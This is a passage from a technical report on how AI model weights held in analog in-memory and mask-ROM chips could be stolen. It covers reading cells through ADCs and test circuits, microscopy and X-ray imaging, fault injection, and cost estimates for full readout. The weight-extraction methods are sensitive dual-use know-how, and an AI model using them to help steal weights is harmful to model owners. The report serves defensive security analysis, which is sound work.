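| Flash | Yes | The owner erases a whole block, then programs cell by cell; some charge remains after erasure | 16 levels per cell; results as precise as with 3-bit to 4-bit weights |
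| SRAM with capacitors | No | The owner can overwrite it at any time | Exact bits, but an inexact calculation |

The simulated figures are from Karfakis and Gupta. The flash figures are from a chip that IBM and Micron built, which Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026) describe in *3D-NAND-CIM*.

SRAM cells are so large that designers often load the model into the same arrays one part at a time. The weights then travel from external memory throughout inference, and anyone who can tap that connection may get an exact copy. *Digital in-memory compute for machine learning applications with input and model security* (Kochar, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for digital in-memory chips by decrypting the model locally, much as *Tessera* does.

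The other three types can hold a whole model permanently, but not exactly. A programming circuit gets each cell close to its target and rarely hits it, which engineers call programming noise. Two readings of the same cell also differ slightly. And the conductance drifts over time. Researchers often model drift in PCM with a power law:

$$G(t) = G(t_0)\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu}$$

If $\nu$ is 0.05, a cell keeps about 57% of its one-second conductance after a day. A chip can correct for uniform fading by scaling up its results, but cells fade at slightly different rates. A cell with a $\nu$ of 0.06 would keep 51%, so no single correction factor would work for both cells.

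### The largest language models so far

Engineers have run language models on real analog chips, but only small ones. *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* (Mackin, Rasch and colleagues, 2025) reports running ALBERT, a compact transformer whose 12 layers share one set of weights. Its 7.1 million weights took up 28.3 million PCM cells, about four per weight. Average accuracy over seven language-understanding tasks was 1.8% below that of the digital version. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in Taalas's HC1, has more than a thousand times as many weights. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) reports running a model larger than ALBERT, with 45 million weights in more than 140 million PCM cells, but that model only transcribes speech.

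The IBM and Micron chip could make much larger models practical. It is a logic chip bonded to 3D flash, which stacks memory cells in tiers, and it holds 24 million weights. Narayanan and colleagues put its density at 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, more than 70 times that of the PCM chip in the speech experiment. At that density, Llama 3.1 8B would need roughly 1,600 mm², about twice the area of HC1. A real product would need more area, because the estimate leaves out the attention circuits and much else. The team tested the chip only on image recognition, where accuracy fell from 96.39% to 95.96% on a task with 10 categories and from 79.8% to 76.57% on one with 100.

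The results for models with billions of weights come from simulations. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) further trained Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B to tolerate analog noise. The models performed comparably to versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit intermediate values, but this training is expensive because it uses billions of tokens.

Karfakis and Gupta tried to reduce analog errors without retraining the model. One cause of these errors is that a few unusually large weights set the scale for a whole array, which leaves only a small part of the conductance range for the others. Their method mixes the weights before programming the array, which spreads out the large values. For example, if the chip stores the sum and difference of 8 and 0, each divided by √2, both stored values are 5.66. Digital circuits later undo the mixing, so in exact arithmetic the model's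 output is unchanged.

Phi-4, which has 14 billion weights, averaged 74.4% on four multiple-choice tests when run digitally. On simulated ReRAM with 6-bit ADCs, it scored 27.0% a day after programming, barely better than guessing. The mixing and some related corrections raised its score to 72.2%. Smaller models recovered less. When Karfakis and Gupta reproduced Büchel's setting, Llama-3.2-1B scored 36.4% unmodified, 42.8% with their method and 45.5% with Büchel's training. For Phi-3-mini, the three scores were 72.9%, 78.4% and 79.7%.

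An analog chip for a useful language model looks feasible in simulation. But the simulation covers 14 billion weights, nearly 2,000 times the 7.1 million in silicon, and it includes only the errors programmed into it.

### The chip has to read its own cells

Memory cells respond too unpredictably to programming pulses for a circuit to set a cell's conductance in one attempt. Instead, the circuit applies a pulse, measures the conductance and repeats this until the conductance is close enough to the target. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *New Security Challenges on Machine Learning Inference Engine*, point out that the measurement goes through the array's ADCs. Designers typically include ADCs for this measurement that are more precise than inference needs. Anyone who can run this program-and-verify loop, or tap the ADCs' digital output, can therefore read the weights.

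An attacker who controls the row inputs can read the weights without the programming mode. In the example above, 0.2 volts on row 1 and nothing on row 2 would produce currents of 2 and 6 microamps. Dividing both by 0.2 gives 10 and 30 microsiemens, the conductances of the two cells in row 1. Reading an array with 512 rows this way takes 512 multiplications, one per row. The PCM chip in the speech experiment takes 256 nanoseconds per multiplication, according to Narayanan and colleagues, so the whole array would take 0.13 milliseconds. At that speed, the multiplications needed to read 8 billion weights would take well under a minute, even with four cells per weight and one array at a time. Collecting the results and repeating the measurements to reduce noise would take longer.

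Encryption can't hide the stored values, because an array multiplies by whatever conductances its cells have. As Huang and colleagues explain, a chip that decrypted its weights first would have to read them out row by row and multiply elsewhere, which defeats the purpose of computing in the array.

The designer also can't leave out the ADCs, since inference needs them too, but can prevent outsiders from choosing the row voltages or seeing the raw column readings. Fixed circuits would feed each layer's results into the next, and the manufacturer would permanently disable the programming mode after loading the weights. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022) note in *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures* that restricting reads makes the model a black box to its users, but they also found that the chip's power use reveals the model's architecture.

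Research chips usually expose their internal operation because their builders need to observe it. The IBM and Micron prototype copies its ADC readings into a memory that an external test board can read. To save area in a future version, Narayanan and colleagues propose replacing its flexible controller with a much simpler one. A controller with fewer operating modes would also give an intruder less to misuse.

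Drift makes it harder to disable programming permanently. In simulations of the first five days after programming, Karfakis and Gupta's vision models lost at most 1.7 percentage points, and a small language model lost more. A chip that stays in service for years may need a refresh, in which a circuit reprograms the cells to their original values. The drifted cells no longer hold those values accurately, so somebody would probably have to keep the weight file and send it to the chip again. The frequency of refreshes matters to a buyer because each one exposes the weights much as starting a model on ordinary hardware does.

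### Reading the cells from outside

If a thief who has the chip cannot read the weights electrically, they can try to read the cells physically. The best published evidence concerns flash memory. *Reverse engineering Flash EEPROM memories using Scanning Electron Microscopy* (Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods, 2016) describes grinding and etching away the silicon from the back of three chips until only a thin oxide covered the memory transistors. Under an electron microscope, cells with trapped charge then differed in brightness from cells without it.

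The results depended on the type of cell:

| Chip | Feature size | Transistors per cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATmega32U4 microcontroller | 0.35 µm | 2 | Clear difference between 0 and 1 |
| AT90SC smart-card chip | 0.21 µm | 2 | Clear difference between 0 and 1 |
| MSP430 microcontroller | 0.35 µm | 1 | Some variation, but 0 and 1 hard to tell apart |

On the first chip, the microscope took 9.5 seconds to capture one image covering 640 bytes, or about 540 cells per second. At that rate, imaging the chip's full 32 kilobytes would take about 8 minutes. Courbon and colleagues estimated that consumables would cost about $100 and renting a microscope about $100 per hour, and that preparing the sample would take about half a day. Working out the right settings took days. They did not measure an error rate, and left reading a whole memory to find one for future work.

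It is hard to say how well this would work on an analog flash chip. At the same speed, one microscope would take about 11 months to read 8 billion weights stored in two cells each. The experiment used chips that were about 15 years old, and newer cells hold fewer electrons. In 3D flash, the cells sit in many tiers, so removing the silicon from the back wouldn't expose them all at once. An analog cell also has more than two states. However, the same team reported in *Direct charge measurement in Floating Gate transistors of Flash EEPROM* that the microscope could characterise how much charge remained in a cell, which is closer to what a thief would need.

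Erasing the chip may not remove everything, which matters for any owner who relies on zeroization. Skorobogatov warned in *Data Remanence in Flash Memory Devices* that some charge remains after each erase operation.

The evidence for PCM and ReRAM is weaker. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that it may be hard to touch a single cell with a microscopic probe without damaging its neighbours, and they consider the ADC outputs an easier target. *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) likewise warns that a state with an advanced laboratory could read cells through the surrounding circuitry. *SNNGX* (2024), which proposes encrypting the weights of brain-inspired networks in ReRAM, assumes that attackers can read the memory even with the power off. These assumptions are reasonable for designing a defence, but they don't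 include the speed, cost or error rate of an attack.

### Whether an imperfect copy is good enough

Analog cells never hold the intended weights exactly, so a thief who reads them gets an approximate copy. This offers little protection, because the chip itself runs on the same approximate values. If its answers are good enough for a commercial product, the weights in its cells are generally worth stealing despite their errors. A thief who ran them on a digital computer would even avoid the rounding in the ADCs. The thief's own measurements add some error, but averaging 16 readings of each cell cuts the random part to a quarter.

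If the cells use distinct levels, a thief may be able to remove most of the errors by rounding each reading to the nearest level. Each cell in the IBM and Micron chip is programmed to one of 16 target levels, so a reading of 6.3 probably means 6. If the total error, including programming noise and drift, has a standard deviation of a quarter of the gap between levels, rounding would get about 95% of the cells right and leave nearly all the rest one level off. With a standard deviation of 0.15 gaps, fewer than one cell in a thousand would be wrong. Rounding doesn't work for designs that allow any conductance within a range, as in Karfakis and Gupta's simulations.

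Phi-4's fall to 27% shows that analog errors can ruin a model that hasn't been prepared for them. But an owner has to prepare any model that runs on these arrays, and a thief would benefit from that preparation too. Büchel and colleagues found that their noise-tolerant models can also run with few bits on digital hardware, which is where a thief would probably want to run them. Karfakis and Gupta's mixing isn't secret, because it uses a standard family of mathematical transformations. A thief would still need the scale factors, corrections and digital layers that go with the array, and an owner could encrypt those.

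#### Copying a model from one chip to another

Huang and colleagues designed a defence that uses the differences between chips. Manufacturing leaves each ADC with its own small, fixed errors. The owner fine-tunes the weights on each chip to compensate for that chip's errors, so they don't match the errors on any other chip.

They tested this in simulation with a small image-recognition network and ReRAM cells that hold one bit each. The network scored about 92% in software and about 91% on its own chip after fine-tuning. It scored between 40% and 70% when copied to other chips. The simulation assumed that the thief had read and reprogrammed every cell accurately, so the whole loss came from the ADCs.

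That is a large loss, but it depends on the type of ADC and the transistor size that Huang and colleagues picked, which made the manufacturing errors matter more. Most designers wouldn't make these choices because they reduce accuracy. Huang and colleagues also concede that a thief could still resell the weights as software, though these might work less well away from their original chip.

A thief with suitable data could presumably also repair the loss by retraining the network for another chip, since fitting it to its own chip took only one or two passes through 50,000 training images. *SNNGX* assumes that attackers have no access to private training data and cannot retrain. That may be fair for a medical model built on confidential scans, but it is much less convincing for a language model, because a thief can find plenty of text and can also train on the stolen chip's answers.

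#### How much fine-tuning can repair

Experiments aimed at making analog chips work give some idea of what a thief could achieve. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) left the noisy analog weights of Llama 3.1 8B unchanged and trained only a small digital adapter. Accuracy on a reasoning task rose from 37.98% to 70.74%, still about 15 points below the digital model. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) also kept the main weights fixed and reported that adapters consistently improved two Llama models under simulated noise.

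Errors are in some ways easier for a thief to repair in a digital copy than on an analog chip. The copy's errors stay the same from one run to the next, whereas the chip adds fresh noise each time, and the thief can adjust every weight instead of only an adapter. It would also make sense to concentrate on the tables that produce queries, keys and values, which *Attention Under Attack* (Rahman and Qian) found to be the most sensitive to analog noise. None of these experiments started from weights extracted from a chip, so it is still uncertain how hard a real copy would be to repair.

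#### Scrambling the weights on purpose

Deliberate scrambling is a better defence than accidental noise. In a second scheme, Huang and colleagues shuffled the order of a layer's inputs before programming the array. The chip uses a key in SRAM to route each input to the right row, and the key is lost when the power goes off. With a random key, shuffling a single layer reduced accuracy to below 20%. *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025) combines a similar keyed shuffle with extra columns that act as a watermark. The watermark can help an owner prove that a leaked model is theirs, but it doesn't prevent the leak.

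Yue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Physical unclonable in-memory computing for simultaneous protecting private data*, tried a related idea on a real 40 nm ReRAM chip. Their coding scheme relies on a physical unclonable function, a circuit that derives a secret from manufacturing variations in its chip. They calculate that an attacker would have to try 5.77 × 10<sup>75</sup> possibilities for an array with 128 columns.

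Numbers this large rule out blind guessing, but an attacker may be able to find the key gradually. In Huang's simulations, a key with half of its 128 positions correct already restored too much accuracy for the scheme to be safe. If accuracy improves as more positions are correct, an attacker who has copied the shuffled weights could test partial guesses and keep the ones that raise accuracy.

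## How weights can be read from a finished ROM chip

Reading a mask ROM involves less guesswork than reading an analog array. Each bit is a shape that the factory either made or left out, and it doesn't drift or fade. A thief who photographs the right layer well enough gets the exact numbers that the chip computes with. In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) assume that a well-equipped attacker can do this. They note that video-game enthusiasts already use open-source software to extract old mask ROMs at scale and preserve the games. But those ROMs are far smaller and coarser than a chip that holds a language model, so they are weak evidence of how long such a chip would take to read.

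### From package to bits

*Circuit Tracing on Integrated Circuit Using FIB Passive Voltage Contrast Effect* (Krechmer, Sorkin and colleagues, 2015) outlines how laboratories usually analyse a competitor's chip. They remove a layer, photograph what lies beneath with a scanning electron microscope, join the photographs into a mosaic, and convert the mosaic into a design file. Then they repeat the process for the next layer.

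1. The laboratory dissolves or cuts away the package to get at the die, the bare piece of silicon inside.
2. It exposes the layer that holds the data. Working from the front, it grinds or etches away the wiring above that layer. Working from the back, it removes the silicon, which uncovers the transistors and their contacts from below.
3. The microscope photographs the layer in many small, overlapping tiles.
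4. Software joins the tiles and corrects for shifts, rotation and distortion.
5. An image-recognition program decides at each position in the grid whether the feature is present, and writes down a 1 or a 0.
6. The laboratory works out which bit belongs where, because neighbouring bits on the chip are often not neighbours in the data.

The second step gets harder as the chip gets bigger. Layers range from a small fraction of a micrometre to a few micrometres thick, and the surface has to stay flat as they are polished away. If the polishing goes slightly deeper on one side, the photographs there show a different layer. Taalas's HC1 die would be about 28 mm across if it were square, so even a very slight tilt would matter.

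For the last step, Zonenberg and colleagues wrote known patterns into two sample chips and looked for them in the images, which they could do because customers can program that type of memory. Working out the full map took about three days. Nobody can write a test pattern into a mask ROM, but a thief might be able to use a chip whose weights are public instead. Taalas sells a platform on which only two metal layers change between models, and HC1 contains a model that anyone can download. Someone who photographed part of an HC1 could compare the images with the public weights to learn how the layout encodes them, then apply that knowledge to a chip with a secret model on the same platform. Taalas's custom number format would complicate the comparison but probably wouldn't prevent it.

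### What the microscope has to show

A ROM's data usually sits in a single layer, because every layer that changes with the data adds to the cost, as IOActive's *Bits to Binary to Bootloader to Glitch* (2024) explains. How hard that layer is to read depends on what distinguishes a 1 from a 0. The table includes fuses and antifuses, which store bits written once after manufacture. Programming breaks a connection in a fuse and makes one in an antifuse.

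| Where the bit is | Difference between 0 and 1 | How a laboratory can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Metal wire or contact | A piece of metal is present or absent | Optical microscope on old chips, SEM on newer ones |
| Transistor | A transistor is present or absent, or its oxide is thin or thick | The same, after removing the metal above |
| Dopants | The silicon contains a different impurity | Chemical staining, or a microscope image that responds to electric charge |
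| Fuse | A metal or silicide link is intact or broken | SEM, or an optical microscope for some older fuses |
| Gate-oxide antifuse | An oxide layer about 1 nm thick is intact or punctured | Transmission electron microscope, one thin slice at a time, or an image that responds to charge |

Dopants are the impurities that make silicon conduct. A factory can make a transistor permanently on or off by changing only the type of dopant, which leaves every visible shape the same. By one estimate, there is only about one dopant atom for every 242 silicon atoms. Designers therefore assumed that nobody could see such a change, and some proposed hiding circuits this way.

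Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, tested that assumption on a purpose-built 180 nm chip. It contained small ROMs in 10 configurations, with 10 copies of each, and the bits differed only in their dopants. After the team polished the chip down to the contacts, an optical microscope showed hardly any difference between them. An SEM showed some contacts clearly brighter than others, and so did a focused ion beam (FIB), which scans the surface with charged atoms instead of electrons.

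The images relied on an effect called passive voltage contrast. The SEM's beam knocks electrons out of the surface and leaves it positively charged. A contact connected to a large conducting region can draw replacement electrons from that region, so the contact's voltage stays low and it looks bright. A contact connected to a small region stays charged, pulls some of the escaping electrons back, and looks dark. The dopants determine the region's size, because current can't easily cross certain boundaries between differently doped silicon.

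Distinguishing all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon took four times the magnification needed for a metal layer, and therefore 16 times as many photographs. Sugawara and colleagues give this as the upper limit of the extra effort. At the lower magnification, one combination looked white and the other three looked black. That might have been enough to read this ROM, because the white combination occurs only in bits set to 0.

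ROMs with implanted dopants are still the hardest to read of the layouts compared in *Reverse Engineering Techniques for Hardware Security Analysis*, a thesis from the Polytechnic University of Turin. But a company that wants to sell many models on one platform has a good reason to avoid them, because the factory adds dopants when it makes the transistors and would have to start almost from scratch for each model. The designs from Taalas and from Liu and colleagues appear to avoid this problem by keeping the weights in the wiring, where they are also easiest to photograph.

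### Electron microscopy from 90 to 28 nm

The best public measurements of large-scale chip imaging come from research on detecting sabotage. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2022) tested whether photographs of a chip would reveal changes a factory had secretly made to a customer's design. One team introduced 10 differences between each of four real chips and its design file. The other team removed the silicon from the back of each chip by milling and chemical etching, photographed the exposed side with a scanning electron microscope, and searched for the differences. They compared standard cells, the small ready-made groups of transistors from which designers build logic.

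| Process | Area imaged | Cells | Microscope time | Differences found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.09 mm² | 453,850 | About 34 hours | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 1.85 mm² | 571,060 | About 23 hours | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 1.05 mm² | 917,819 | About 53 hours | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 0.96 mm² | 1,467,851 | About 36 hours | 7 of 10 | 360 |

The analysis software needed another two to five hours per chip. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. On the 28 nm chip, the software missed three cells that the first team had swapped for others and raised a false alarm for about one cell in 4,100.

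Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) improved on this in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* by reanalysing the same images with better software. To remove most of the noise, they used an average of many examples of a cell as the reference, rather than the first example. Their method found every difference on all four chips and raised fewer false alarms on three of them. It did worse on the 65 nm chip, where it often mistook bright blemishes for contacts.

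They also found pairs of cells that do different things but look the same or nearly the same in the photographs. Many of these pairs are opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on, and an inverter, which reverses it. Images that respond to dopants might distinguish some of them, but Dorschel and colleagues expect such images to be extremely costly for a whole die. Sugawara's result therefore shows that hiding data in dopants isn't safe in principle, but not that anyone could read gigabytes of it from a modern chip.

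Stealing weights from a ROM differs from these experiments in two ways. Both teams had the design file and only had to check the chip against it, while a thief starts without that file, which makes the work harder. But the software has an easier task with a ROM, because it has to recognise only a few kinds of feature instead of a whole library of cells. The rate of one false alarm in 4,100 cells could therefore overstate or understate the error rate for ROM bits.

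A weight thief can also tolerate more errors than someone stealing a cryptographic key. One wrong bit makes a key useless, but a model would probably still work with a few wrong weights in every 10,000. Nobody seems to have tested this with weights from a photographed ROM. Alignment errors do more damage than isolated misreadings, because if the software skips one row where two tiles meet, every later weight in that block ends up in the wrong place.

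### X-ray images of smaller chips

X-rays can pass through all the layers of a chip, so a laboratory could in principle image the wiring without removing it. The sharpest method is ptychography. A narrow X-ray beam moves across the sample in overlapping steps, and a detector records the scattering pattern at each position. A computer then calculates the structure that would produce those patterns. Repeating the scan from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

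In 2017, a team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland reported imaging chips at a resolution of 14.6 nm in *High-resolution non-destructive three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits*. One of the chips was a commercial processor whose design the team did not know. The piece they imaged was about 10 µm across, with its narrowest lines around 45 nm wide, according to Robinson's *Ptychographic x-ray tomography of integrated circuits in three dimensions with high resolution* (2017).

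The institute has since reached 4 nm, which is sharp enough to show individual transistors on a 7 nm chip. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) explains how the team replaced each long exposure with a burst of short ones, so that software could correct for tiny movements during the scan. The chip was an AMD Ryzen processor made by TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers detail revolutionary new X-ray tech for seeing inside computer chips*. This scan is the closest published experiment to HC1's 6 nm process. But the sample was less than 5 µm wide, and the team had to cut it out of the chip with an ion beam, as EPFL's *X-ray world record* describes. The scan took 40 hours, though Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that a brighter X-ray source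 could in theory cut this to one hour.

Sharper images take much longer because they need far more X-rays. *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* gives the relationship for a sample that absorbs few of them. If $r$ is the size of the smallest detail, then the number of photons needed for a given volume is

$$N \propto \frac{1}{r^4}$$

Going from 14.6 nm to 4 nm therefore takes about 177 times as many photons for the same volume.

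X-ray microscopes have covered larger pieces at coarser resolutions. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) reports scanning a 25 by 93 µm piece of a 16 nm chip in 12.5 hours. Computing the two-dimensional views used as the reference for testing a faster method took another 362 hours on eight graphics processors. The scan alone was about 140 times slower per unit of area than Puschner's SEM on the 28 nm chip, but it recorded the sample in three dimensions, whereas the SEM photographed only one exposed surface.

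Ordinary tomography also needs a sample that is narrow from every side, which is why laboratories cut out small pieces. Laminography avoids this by rotating a flat sample at a tilt. *LamNI* describes a laminography instrument that can join many smaller scans to cover an area of up to 12 by 12 mm. In its first demonstration on a chip, the instrument imaged an area about 49 µm on each side with a resolution of 18.9 nm. The chip was made with a 16 nm process.

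All of these experiments used synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce very bright X-rays. A state with a synchrotron could arrange access easily, but a criminal group would presumably have to disguise its purpose. Laboratory instruments are much less capable. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports imaging about 1,200 µm³ of a 130 nm chip in just over 10 hours, and estimates that under two hours would have given similar quality. It also says that the semiconductor industry has no great options for fast, non-destructive in-house imaging below 500 nm.

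Research in 2026 has extended these methods. *BeST* (2026) reports scanning part of a 40 nm microcontroller with X-rays after thinning it from the back. *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections* (2026) used a gold test pattern instead of a chip. *3D atomic-scale metrology of strain relaxation and roughness in Gate-All-Around transistors* used electrons instead of X-rays to measure the newest type of transistor almost atom by atom, but only in individual prototypes. None of these experiments recovered the contents of a memory, and there seems to be no published readout of a complete ROM at 7 nm or below. Aidukas and colleagues say that high-resolution X-ray imaging is too slow for inspecting microchips on a large scale, but their images show that a state laboratory could see the features.

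### A memory that sellers thought unreadable

Antifuses had a better reputation than ROM for resisting readout, and at least one seller described their contents as virtually impossible to detect. In the kind used in modern chips, a high voltage programs a bit by puncturing an insulating layer about 1 nm thick. A scanning electron microscope can't show the hole. A transmission electron microscope can, but it needs a separate thin slice for each bit or short row of bits, and one commercial laboratory quoted just over $3,000 per slice. Zonenberg and colleagues estimated that reading a 256-bit key at that price would cost more than half a million dollars.

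Researchers read the antifuses of the RP2350, a cheap microcontroller that Raspberry Pi makes on a 40 nm process. Raspberry Pi had offered a reward to anyone who could extract a secret from them. The team polished the chip down to its lowest metal layer, removed the rest of that layer with a focused ion beam, and used the same beam to image the memory. The beam's positive charge switched the memory transistors on slightly. Charge could drain away only through punctured antifuses, so contacts with a programmed bit looked bright. Bright and dark contacts differed by more than 100 shades of grey, which is more than enough for software to tell them apart reliably.

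The memory has 24 blocks of 4,096 bits each. After about a day of preparation, reading one block took roughly an hour, so reading the whole memory would take about another day. An ion-beam instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars, but universities rent them out for around $200 an hour, or about twice that with a trained operator. An attacker who has practised on blank chips needs only one target chip.

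The attack can't always recover individual bits, because two bits share each contact and the image shows only whether at least one of them is a 1. A dark contact means both are 0, which happens a quarter of the time if the bits are random. Otherwise, three combinations remain possible. This often doesn't matter for keys, because designers are likely to leave the other half of the memory page empty. If weights filled the memory, this version of the attack would lose much of the data. The team suggested ways to read the two bits separately but had not yet made them work.

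Preparing the sample can also destroy the data. In one test, a different method of removing layers left an excellent surface but programmed every antifuse in the array to 1. A mask ROM that stores its data in metal can't be overwritten this way, because its bits change only if the metal is removed.

Zonenberg and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume an attacker can't read a given type of memory. Hidden bits are hard to protect because a chip can use a bit only if it makes some electrical difference, and an attacker with a fine enough probe can measure that difference too. Doing this billions of times may still be too slow. The RP2350's antifuses hold about 12 kilobytes, while HC1 holds at least 3 gigabytes of weights, roughly 244,000 times as much.

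### Reading the ROM through its own test circuits

An attacker may be able to read the weights without a microscope, through the circuits used to test the chip. Manufacturers use these circuits to test every chip because some come out of the factory with defects.

The most common testing aid is a scan chain. A digital chip contains many flip-flops, small circuits that each hold one bit between steps of a calculation. In test mode, the chip connects them end to end. The tester shifts in a chosen pattern, lets the chip run for one step, and shifts out the result. This finds faults quickly because the tester can set and inspect almost any part of the logic.

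A scan chain would let an attacker read weights. In a chip with a ROM, the attacker could set the address, let the chip fetch a row, and shift out the contents. A chip without addresses can also be vulnerable. In the Hardwired-Neurons design, for example, an attacker could use the scan chain to feed a layer one input at a time and recover its whole table, much as with an analog array.

Some chips have a dedicated test port for their memories, which is faster because it doesn't shift out everything else on the chip. If such a port delivered 50 million bits per second, copying HC1's 3 to 6 gigabytes would take 8 to 16 minutes. A third possibility is a debug port, which lets engineers stop a chip's processor and read its memory while they look for software faults. A chip that only runs inference may not need one, but a small processor that manages the chip might still have one.

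Manufacturers can test a ROM without letting anyone read its contents. In a built-in self-test, a circuit on the chip reads every row and combines the results into a short checksum, which the tester compares with the expected value. A 64-bit checksum can reveal an error, but it is too small to contain gigabytes of weights. It is less helpful for finding which bit failed. Engineers need that information to improve a new manufacturing process, so they have a reason to keep fuller access, at least on early chips.

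After testing, manufacturers often disable the test mode by programming a fuse. The security of all the weights then depends on that fuse and the circuit that checks it. An attacker can try fault injection, for instance by briefly disturbing the supply voltage so that the chip misreads the fuse or skips a check. Another entrant in Raspberry Pi's competition used fault injection to extract the RP2350's antifuse contents without an ion beam, and published the attack in December 2024. IOActive shows how a ROM's contents can help an attacker plan such a voltage attack, and argues that this makes the attack feasible for people without a six-figure budget.

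Test access matters even if the chips never leave a guarded building, because some circuit boards connect a chip's test port to a management controller that software can reach. If the port still works, a remote intruder might be able to copy the weights. Li budgets $4 to $6 for testing each device but doesn't consider test access as a way to steal the weights. The only attack Li gives an estimate for is physical reverse engineering, which Li says would take three to six months on a 28 nm process. A buyer should ask the manufacturer which test modes can output stored weights, how it disables them, and whether the host can reach the port.

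### A regular pattern over a very large area

Reading a ROM is much easier than reverse-engineering ordinary logic, which requires identifying every type of cell and tracing the wires between cells through many layers. A ROM's regular structure makes it stand out in a photograph, and the thief needs only the layer or layers that carry the data. Because the same few features repeat billions of times, software can average thousands of examples to learn what each feature looks like, as Dorschel and colleagues did with standard cells.

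The thief can also use the data itself to find mistakes. Weights in a trained model follow characteristic patterns, and most are close to zero, so a block that the software has read upside down or with its bits in the wrong order would probably look wrong. The thief can also load the recovered weights into an ordinary computer and see whether the model produces sensible text. If polishing damages part of one chip, the thief can read that part from another chip with the same model, which has the same pattern in the same place.

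How much of this applies depends on the design. The Hardwired-Neurons chips have regular circuitry underneath, but their weights are in wires that cross each other on four layers, so a thief would have to follow each wire to its end instead of checking for a feature at a fixed position. These upper wires are coarser and easier to photograph than the ones near the transistors, but a single break in the image could leave several weights uncertain.

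The chip's size is the main obstacle for a thief. HC1 measures 815 mm², nearly 850 times the area that Puschner's team imaged on the 28 nm chip, and its finest features are much smaller. Even at the speed of that experiment, one microscope would take about three and a half years to photograph a single layer.

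## Estimating the cost of a full readout, and how design can raise it

Three and a half years per layer is a high estimate of the time a thief would need. It assumes the thief photographs all of HC1 at the speed of a research team that was checking about one square millimetre. A thief needs to photograph only the part of the die that holds weights, and could set up the microscope for speed. Nobody has published all the inputs for a proper estimate, so the best available one is a range whose top is more than 100 times its bottom.

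### Photographing HC1

The time for one layer depends on the area $A$, the width $p$ of a pixel and the number of pixels $R$ that the microscope records per second:

$$t = \frac{A}{p^2 R}$$

This estimate assumes that half the die, about 408 mm², is weight memory. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) guesses that ROM and SRAM account for most of the chip's transistors, but doesn't give the split between them. If pixels are 10 nm wide, each layer has 4.1 trillion of them, or about 500 for each of the 8 billion weights. If one microscope images 10 million pixels per second, which allows 100 nanoseconds per pixel and no time to move between tiles, it needs 4.7 days per layer.

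The assumption about area matters least, since the time would only double if weights filled the whole die. Pixel width matters more because the formula squares it, so halving it to 5 nm would raise the time to 19 days. Speed matters most, because Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours for 0.96 mm² of their 28 nm chip, and at that speed 408 mm² would take 21 months, 135 times as long as the first estimate. They may have had little reason to hurry over such a small area, but theirs is a measured speed, unlike the 10 million pixels per second assumed in the first estimate.

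A thief may have to photograph both of the metal layers that Taalas changes for each model.

### Photographing the Hardwired-Neurons chips

The 16 chips that Liu and colleagues designed have a total area of 13,232 mm². They store their weights in upper wires, which the factory can print with a half-pitch (roughly the width of one wire) of 40 to 45 nm. An image with 20 nm pixels would have about two pixels across each wire, which is barely enough to follow it. Each layer of the full set would then require 33 trillion pixels, which would take 38 days at the assumed speed. The weight arrays cover 573 mm² of each chip, so a thief who imaged just those arrays would need 27 days per layer.

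The table adds the cost of renting a microscope at $100 per hour, the rate Courbon's team used in 2016. Renting a suitable one may cost more today.

| Chip and assumptions | Area | Time per layer, one microscope | Rent per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC1, 10 nm pixels, assumed speed | 408 mm² | 4.7 days | $11,000 |
| HC1, 5 nm pixels, assumed speed | 408 mm² | 19 days | $45,000 |
| HC1, speed measured on the 28 nm chip | 408 mm² | 21 months | $1.5 million |
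| Hardwired-Neurons, whole dies, 20 nm pixels, assumed speed | 13,232 mm² | 38 days | $92,000 |
| Hardwired-Neurons, weight arrays only, 20 nm pixels, assumed speed | 9,171 mm² | 27 days | $64,000 |
| Hardwired-Neurons, weight arrays only, speed measured on the 28 nm chip | 9,171 mm² | 39 years | $34 million |

Four metal layers carry the weights in this design, so photographing all of them would cost between about $250,000 and $138 million. The vertical connections between the layers might need separate photographs. Using several microscopes on different chips at once shortens the job but doesn't reduce its cost.

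The estimated cost for two layers of HC1 is about $23,000 to $3 million. The lower figure is well within the $1 million budget that RAND assigns to a crime syndicate, and the upper figure is within the budget of a state's standard operations. The upper figure for the larger design would require a top-priority state operation.

### Preparation, alignment and spoiled layers

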